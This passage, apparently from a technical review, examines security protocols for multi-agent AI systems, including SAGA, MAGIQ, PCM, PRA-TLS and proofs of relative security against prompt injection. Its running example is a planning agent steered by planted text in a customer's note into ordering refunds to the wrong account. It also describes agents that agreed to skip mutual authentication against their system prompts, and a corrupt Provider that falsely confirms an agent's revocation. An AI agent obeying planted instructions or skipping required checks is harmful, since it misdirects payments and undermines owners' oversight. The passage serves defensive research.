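Completion rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 almost always completed the A2A process and one of the credential processes but often failed at the other, although the prompts were largely the same. Agents forgot data they had already received, waited indefinitely for a message that wasn't coming, or disagreed about which step they had reached. Some left out or misspelled a field when passing on a credential. The signature then no longer matched the text, so these mistakes stopped the process but didn't let an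 impostor in.

One run out of more than 800 had a more serious failure. An agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed, with no attacker trying to persuade them, that authentication in one direction was enough. The issuer then went ahead with the credential, although the system prompts required authentication in both directions.

A standard symbolic model of this protocol can't contain that run, because an honest party's process has no option to skip a step. The agents also differ from the steered planning agent, which carries out the protocol correctly. They are closer to what Basin and colleagues call a skilled human, who knows the steps but sometimes slips. Even one such failure in hundreds of runs matters, because an attacker could try many times and a credential stays useful after the run in which an agent obtained it.

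Newer models would probably complete more of the runs. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that the results depend on their implementation and don't prove that language models can never manage such procedures. They nevertheless plan to let an ordinary program handle the exchange of credentials. The language model would still start conversations, decide which credentials to share and interpret the claims in the other agent's credentials. That division would make the honest-party assumption reasonable again for the authentication steps, but not for the choices left to the model.

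### One key, several agents

A symbolic model identifies a party by its name and keys. An AI agent is harder to identify this way because the shop can start ten copies of the payments agent within a minute and give them all the same key.

The model can represent ten copies of an agent that share a key as one party taking part in ten runs at once. Agreement assures the planning agent that one of the copies took part, but not which one. If planted text has steered one copy, its signatures look the same as those of the other nine, and revoking the key stops all ten.

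Copies can also undermine injective agreement. Suppose the payments agent rejects duplicates by keeping a list of refunded orders instead of sending a nonce. If each copy keeps its own list, an attacker can deliver one signed request to all ten copies, and the shop pays ten times. A model with a single shared list would miss this. In their 2010 slides, Cremers and Basin say their tool couldn't represent variables shared between runs, so it couldn't have modelled the shared list either. The nonce exchange avoids the problem because each copy accepts only a reply to its own N.

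A thief who copies the key creates an unauthorised copy of the agent. Milner studied how the other parties could detect this. The theft may leave no evidence, but using the key can. In ANSI-41, an early North American standard for mobile phones, the phone and the network each counted the phone's calls, and a mismatch suggested that someone had cloned the phone. Unreliable networks often caused mismatches for honest customers, so phone companies couldn't safely cut off a phone automatically. Milner designed detection protocols that avoid such false alarms and verified them with Tamarin. He also proved that any protocol of this kind must store some information between sessions.

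A counter would treat the shop's own ten copies as clones unless all ten shared the same counter. It also wouldn't detect steering. Milner defines misuse as an action that would not occur if all participants honestly followed the protocol, and the steered planning agent does follow the protocol.

Like a workload certificate, a signing key can remain valid after the agent behind it has changed. The bank may have agreed to accept the planning agent's requests after months of good results with one language model and prompt, but the shop can replace either without changing the key. A symbolic model has no event for this replacement, because the agent's role in the protocol does not change.

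Akram and colleagues distinguish a secure channel, which protects messages in transit "but not at the end points", from a trusted channel, which is also tied to the current state of the devices at each end. They mention a smart-card standard that treats the card as a secure endpoint because it resists tampering. Tamper resistance could protect an agent's key and help reveal a changed model or prompt, but it would not stop the agent from acting on a customer's note.

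## What do the published remedies add, and what do they assume?

A shop can't be sure that its planning agent will ignore instructions in a customer's note. Researchers have published designs that let the shop limit whom the agent contacts, demand evidence for the agent's claims, check which program is running, or prove that planted text can't extract certain secrets. Each design puts the decisive check in ordinary software outside the language model, so a shop that adopts one has to trust that software.

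### Limiting whom an agent can reach

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built *SAGA*, a system in which every agent has a human owner and a central service called the Provider controls who may contact the agent. An outside identity service confirms that each owner is a real person. Only owners can register agents, which they do by giving the Provider the agent's address, its public keys, a batch of one-time public keys and a contact policy. The owner signs the address and the keys, so nobody can alter them unnoticed.

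A contact policy is a list of name patterns, each with a number of one-time keys. In the paper's example, a particular calendar agent at a company gets 15 keys, the company's other calendar agents get 10 each, and its remaining agents get 25 each. The most specific matching pattern applies, and an agent that matches no pattern can't make contact. The shop could give its planning agent 50 keys for contacting the payments agent, and give the courier company's agent none.

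When the planning agent A wants to contact the payments agent B, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A asks the Provider for B's details. The Provider checks B's policy and hands over one of B's one-time keys.
2. A and B open a mutually authenticated TLS connection, and A presents the one-time key.
3. Both agents derive the same secret by Diffie-Hellman, using A's long-term key and B's one-time key.
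4. B creates a token containing a random value, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and A's public key. B encrypts the token under the shared secret and sends it to A.
5. A attaches the token to each request. B checks that it issued the token to A and that neither limit has passed.

When the token runs out, A has to get another one-time key from the Provider. The Provider takes no part in the agents' conversation, so it doesn't slow down every message.

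Syros and colleagues consider an attacker who can register malicious agents, take over a legitimate one, make an agent copy itself, pass an agent's keys and tokens to another agent, or try to create many identities. SAGA blocked seven of the eight attacks they tested, including attempts to use an expired token or another agent's token or registration details. Like the scripted attacks on AIP tokens, these tests mainly confirm that the software enforces its own rules.

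In the eighth attack, the malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long it communicated. A planning agent steered by a customer's note is in the same position. If its token allows ten requests, it can order ten wrong refunds before it needs another key. It can then get one unless the owner has noticed and changed the policy. An agent that receives another agent's keys and tokens has the same limits as the original agent.

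The limits trade safety against speed. For m requests, with at most Q requests per token, the added delay is

(round trip to the Provider + time for cryptography) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where ⌈m/Q⌉ is m/Q rounded up. A hundred requests at ten per token need ten visits to the Provider. A higher Q means fewer visits but gives a compromised agent more requests to misuse. With Q set to ten and the agents and the Provider on three continents, Syros and colleagues put the overhead at 0.165 seconds per task. Their fastest task took about 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

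In *MAGIQ*, Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026) point out that ProVerif proofs cover the basic security of SAGA's messages, but that SAGA has no formal model of what enforcing a policy means. MAGIQ, which shares two authors with SAGA, has such a model and a proof for it, and uses post-quantum cryptography. It also limits the number of messages an agent may send, as well as the number it may receive.

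MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. An agent starts from a secret value s₀ and computes

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁)

up to sₙ, where H is a hash function. The agent's owner signs sₙ. To use up one unit of its budget, the agent reveals the value before the last one it showed, starting with sₙ₋₁, and the receiver hashes it to check. Nobody else can work backwards along the chain, and the agent reaches the end after n messages. This turns a number in a policy into something the receiver can verify, though a message that names the wrong account costs one unit, like any other.

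### When the central service is corrupt

SAGA and MAGIQ both assume that the Provider follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from what passes through it. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had also worked on SAGA, dropped this assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They ran 16 attacks from compromised parts of the Provider and grouped the results into six kinds of harm. A corrupt Provider can shut out legitimate users, admit users without checking who they are, leak personal data, ignore owners' instructions about their agents, allow forbidden contact, or block permitted contact.

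The fourth kind of harm matters most for oversight. If an owner discovers that an agent is misbehaving and tells the Provider to revoke it, the Provider may confirm the revocation even though the agent remains active. The exchange can still be fully authenticated, because the false confirmation does come from the Provider.

Laws and colleagues propose four remedies. Throughput here means the rate at which the system can handle requests to contact an agent, as a share of SAGA's normal rate.

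| Reply | How it works | Throughput | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | Several copies of the Provider must agree on every operation | About 1% | Fewer than a third of the copies are corrupt |
| SAGA-MON | A monitor compares requests and responses with changes in the database | About 95% | The monitor and the records it reads are genuine |
| SAGA-AUD | Users send test requests whose correct answers they know | About 85% | The Provider can't tell a test from an ordinary request |
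| SAGA-HYB | Sensitive agents use the voting copies, and others use cheaper protection | Depends on the mix | The assumptions of each part |

SAGA-BFT needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f corrupt ones, whereas 2f + 1 are enough if copies may crash but never send false messages. The extra copies and rounds of voting account for most of the overhead. In an estimate for agents in Europe and Asia, the delay rose from about 0.3 seconds to 2.5. That is less than the 8 to 34 seconds the language models took, so a shop might accept it for an agent that moves money. A hybrid with one voting group out of ten had an average delay of about 0.6 seconds.

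Voting prevents a corrupt copy from changing the outcome, while monitoring and auditing only detect misconduct after it happens. The monitor in Laws and colleagues' experiment allowed 100 milliseconds for a request to show up in the database, and it caught every attack that they introduced. For auditing, they derive the expected time to detection as

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

where δ is the time between rounds of tests, m is the number of tests in a round, α is the probability that the Provider cheats on a given request, and q is the probability that a test exposes the cheating. With three effective tests every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats 30% of the time and tests that always work, this comes to about 23 seconds. Nobody knows α in advance, however, and a refund that goes out in those 23 seconds may be impossible to recover.

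None of the four remedies prevents leaks of personal data. They check whether the Provider gives correct answers, and a Provider can answer every request correctly while copying its users' details to someone else. The voting design assumes that its copies don't all fail together, which is more plausible if different organisations run them on different software.

### Evidence for what an agent claims

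SAGA controls which agents may contact the payments agent but doesn't check whether what they say is true. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) starts from a refund request much like the shop's, in which one agent asks another for a refund and adds that a person called Alice approved it. A valid signature from the sender doesn't help if the sender is the party in doubt. In PCM, short for Proof-Carrying Messages, each claim therefore comes with records that the sending agent couldn't have written.

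The records come from a signer, a separate program that holds all the keys. The agent asks the signer's permission for each tool call, and the signer adds its decision to a log that nobody can edit. If the agent runs the tool itself, the result enters the log marked as the agent's own report, but if a trusted executor runs it, the executor reports the result directly. Only records from a source other than the agent, such as an executor, a network monitor or a person who gave an approval, can prove a claim.

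The receiver can check that a record belongs to the log without having the whole log or a connection to the signer. The signer arranges hashes of the records in a tree and signs the hash at the top. For a log of n records, the agent supplies about log₂ n other hashes, or about 20 for a million records. The receiver combines these with the record's own hash and checks that the result matches the signed hash.

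Each claim then gets one of three results:

- Proven means that a record from someone other than the agent establishes the claim.
- Unproven means that the evidence is missing, is only the agent's word, or can't be matched to the claim with certainty.
- Failed means that the claim is malformed, its evidence doesn't check out, or the records contradict it.

These lead to three verdicts on the whole message. The receiver rejects a message if any claim fails, if the message is a replay, or if it asks for more than the sender may request. If nothing fails but something rests on the sender's word, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat that part as testimony, not fact. This keeps the receiver from treating an honest agent without evidence as a liar, or a dishonest agent's own report as proof. The receiver accepts all other messages.

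PCM has only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a particular call, that the agent reached a particular internet host, and that it wrote a file with particular contents. None of these covers "the coat has arrived at the warehouse" or "the bank has paid". Adding a type requires exact rules for when a claim of that type counts as proven, and a trusted source for the records.

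In an early version of PCM, a receiver that acted on the verdict alone would have accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. PCM now lets the sender claim that an approval covers the current request. The receiver accepts this claim as proven only if the approved call has the same details as the request or created the permission that the request relies on.

Permissions in PCM can only narrow as agents pass them on, as in AIP, but agents never sign them. The signer creates the first permission only after a named person has approved its exact terms, and that permission lasts at most 24 hours. In Ghosh's example, the permission fixes the order number and caps the amount. If it also fixed the account, the receiver would reject a steered planning agent's request naming a different account.

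### How strong is the benchmark result?

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained false claims, forged or reused evidence, or authority that the sender didn't have. Ghosh calls all of them lies. PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as accept-unproven and accepted ten. Other ways of checking messages did much worse:

| What the receiver uses | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
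|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 |
| Fetch.ai's uAgents, which signs each message for one receiver | 702 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | 682 |
| SCITT, which checks that records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | 509 |
| AP2 | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and signed web requests together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on genuine but outdated evidence. In five, a test had passed and then failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, a file had since been overwritten. A record can prove that something happened, but not that the result still holds. Ghosh had stated this limit before running the benchmark. A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence. A planned version of PCM would also include every later record from the same run.

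The comparison with other protocols is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Ghosh designed PCM, chose the kinds of lie and built the benchmark. For the rows from signed agent cards to AP2, Ghosh tested models based on the protocols' specifications, not the protocols' own software, and wrote those models after seeing PCM's results. The other protocols also have narrower aims. AP2 and Verifiable Intent record who authorised a purchase, so they do not cover the 450 lies about tests, hosts and files. But some choices in the models favour the other protocols. Ghosh estimates that AP2 itself would accept about 553 of the lies, because its model rejected some only for lack of data.

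PCM's own score also comes from a rerun of the benchmark. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Before the rerun, Ghosh fixed the flaws that the first run had exposed and added messages to test the fixes. This is a sensible way to develop a protocol, but the final score doesn't measure how PCM would handle kinds of lie that its designer hadn't considered.

Ghosh wrote down four hypotheses before the first run, and two of them failed. One was that PCM would accept no lies. The other was that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims with suitable evidence, but it proved 97.4%. The two honest claims it failed to prove were about requests to a website that answered with an error. The agent had reached the site, but the log recorded only that the call had failed. The other two hypotheses held. PCM never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written verifiers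 agreed on all 926 messages.

Checking a message takes about a millisecond. The infrastructure is the greater burden, since PCM protects the payments agent only if the signer and the executors are honest. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records together. Ghosh suggests running the signer under separate control from the agents, and outside witnesses can make a rewritten log detectable. Even with an honest signer, a steered agent can still request anything its permissions allow.

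### Evidence about which program is running

PCM's receiver has to assume that the executor is running the right software. Attestation can provide evidence of that. The TPM reports in the avionics study covered what a device loaded at startup. *PRA-TLS* goes further by measuring an application while it runs, though it covers ordinary software, not AI agents.

The work concerns enclaves, protected areas of a computer's memory that even the operating system can't read. A bank might keep a signing key in one. Existing attestation can show that an enclave contains the right code, but it doesn't cover the ordinary program that calls the enclave. If someone tampers with that program, a genuine enclave may process false inputs.

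PRA-TLS adds a trusted background program that examines the caller. When a remote verifier sends a nonce, the background program hashes the caller's code and computes

evidence = H(nonce, hash of the code)

The TPM signs this value together with its record of how the machine started. The verifier checks both against its list of approved values.

Valid evidence could still come from the wrong computer, so in PRA-TLS the application and the background program each have an enclave that derives a key from the hardware. The two keys match only if both enclaves are on the same machine. The background program's enclave encrypts the nonce with its key, and the application's enclave checks the result before passing the evidence on.

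The researchers modelled the exchange in Tamarin with a Dolev-Yao attacker who controls the messages between the application, its enclave and the background program. Tamarin proved that whenever the verifier accepts evidence, the verifier had issued the nonce, the background program had produced evidence with the same values, and the two enclaves had derived the same key. It also proved that the verifier never accepts the same nonce twice, and found that the protocol can complete normally. Unlike the avionics script, the PRA-TLS model includes the comparison with approved values, so its proofs bear on whether altered software can pass.

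PRA-TLS works only if its measurements are accurate. Enclaves normally appeal to people who don't want to trust the operating system, but PRA-TLS requires them to trust the core of the operating system, the start-up software, the background program and the rules that restrict access to the TPM. It assumes that nobody compromises any of these while the machine is running. The model also assumes that the TLS connection is secure and leaves the enclave's own attestation to earlier work.

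The median time to set up a connection was 1,301 milliseconds, compared with less than 3 for ordinary TLS. Creating a new certificate took only about 173 milliseconds of this. An approval service that keeps a connection open all day could tolerate the delay.

Attestation would reveal that someone had replaced the planning agent's program, but not that a customer's note had steered the agent, because the note changes nothing that PRA-TLS measures. A verifier can't hold an approved hash for a note nobody has written yet. Even a signed record of the exact note would show only what the agent had read, not whether the model treated a sentence in it as an instruction.

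### Proofs about what planted text can extract

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, assumes that the model may obey planted text and asks what the attacker can learn as a result. Noninterference here would protect secrets from the attacker, whereas in Garby and colleagues' language it protects trusted actions from untrusted inputs. It would require that nothing the attacker sees depend on the user's private data, which is too strict for a useful assistant. If Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker can learn the calendar by asking, and Alice has accepted that.

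Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or refuses each tool call. But the reference agent's model never acts on instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if planted text lets the attacker learn only what the attacker could also have learned from the reference agent.

To make this exact, take two runs r₁ and r₂ in which the private data differ but the attacker does the same things. The runs leak if the attacker can tell them apart:

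Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Act is what the attacker does, and Obs is what the attacker sees. Relative security requires that if the real agent leaks the difference between two sets of private data, the reference agent can leak it too. By this standard, planted text that makes the assistant send Alice's password reset code is a breach, because no request would make the reference agent send that. Planted text that makes the assistant send her calendar isn't a breach, because a genuine meeting request would have got the same reply.

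The definition considers which secrets the attacker can tell apart but ignores how quickly the attacker can do so. Suppose the reference agent answers "yes" or "no" to a single guess at a secret number. For any two numbers, some guess would tell them apart, so an agent that revealed the number would still count as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version.

The attacker is deliberately powerful, writing the untrusted text and choosing which passages the model treats as instructions and when the model follows them. These instructions may use anything in the agent's memory. A proof therefore doesn't depend on how often an attack succeeds against a particular model, which changes with every release. The main restriction is that the timing is fixed in advance, so it can't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.

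Dongol reaches verdicts on 25 small example agents. These are some of them:

| Defence | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|
| None, with a tool that can send data out | No |
| The monitor withdraws that tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text | Yes |
| The plan has the tool withdrawn before the first untrusted text | Yes |
| The plan has the tool withdrawn later | No |
| A person approves the use of a tool, but not what the agent sends with it | No |
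| A person approves the exact message | Yes, if the attacker sees only the messages; no, if the attacker also sees their timing |

The second row is an instance of a general theorem. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could make the agent use, and does so when the agent first reads such text, then every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages. The theorem covers instructions that each lead to one tool call. Dongol checked the theory and the examples in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

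A verdict carries over to real software only if several parts of the system are trustworthy. The model must be unable to skip steps in the plan and must reach tools only through the monitor, and the attacker must be unable to write to sources the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, for example, isn't a trusted source. The plan also has to exist before the agent reads anything untrusted. An agent whose model chooses every step as it goes has no plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

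The guarantee is too narrow for the refund. Paying the wrong account may reveal nothing private, and Dongol's work covers neither systems of several agents nor harmful actions that don't leak data. Withdrawing tools would also be awkward, because the planning agent has to read the customer's note before it asks for a refund. If reading the note removed its ability to send messages, no customer would get a refund. This restriction would still satisfy relative security, because the reference agent loses the same ability. Even a monitor that refused everything would pass. Approving the exact message suits the refund better because it lets the agent keep working.

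### What each design requires and covers

The table compares the designs on the four attackers from the previous section. PRA-TLS represents attestation in general, and relative security represents agents that use a defence with a proof.

| | SAGA | PCM | PRA-TLS | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be trusted | The Provider, or enough of its copies or monitors; the identity checks on owners | The signer, the executors and the people who approve | The TPM and processor, the core of the operating system, the measuring program and the list of approved values | The plan, the program that runs it, the monitor and the trusted sources |
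| Outsider on the network | Relies on TLS | Rejects forged and replayed messages | Rejects forged and replayed evidence | Not modelled |
| Dishonest participant | Refuses contact or limits it | Withholds proof from false claims and rejects requests beyond the sender's permissions | Rejects programs that aren't on the list | Covered only as a writer of text that the agent reads |
| Thief with an agent's key | Limits the number of requests and their duration | Gives the thief no more authority than the agent had | Can expose a thief who uses the key from an unapproved program | Not modelled |
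| Author of text that steers an agent | Limits how many requests the agent can make, but not what they contain | Limits requests to what a person permitted | No protection | Prevents added leaks under the proved defences, but not other harmful actions |

The trusted parts are easier to defend than a language model because they do a fixed job and don't take instructions from customers' notes. But compromising some of them does more damage. A steered planning agent can misuse its own authority, whereas a corrupt Provider can undermine every agent registered with it, and a stolen signing key defeats every check that relies on that key. The study of SAGA's Provider is unusual because it examines what happens when the trusted part fails and measures the overhead of protecting it.

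The designs could work together. SAGA could block unknown agents from reaching the payments agent, PCM could require evidence of the approval, and attestation could check the signer's software. None of the papers analyses this combination. Zheng and colleagues found failures between protocols, so the designs may not keep all their guarantees when combined.

The best protection against the refund to the wrong account is a permission or approval that names the account, together with software that refuses to refund any other. As with Yu and colleagues' protocol, this protects the shop only if whoever gives the approval notices a wrong account number.
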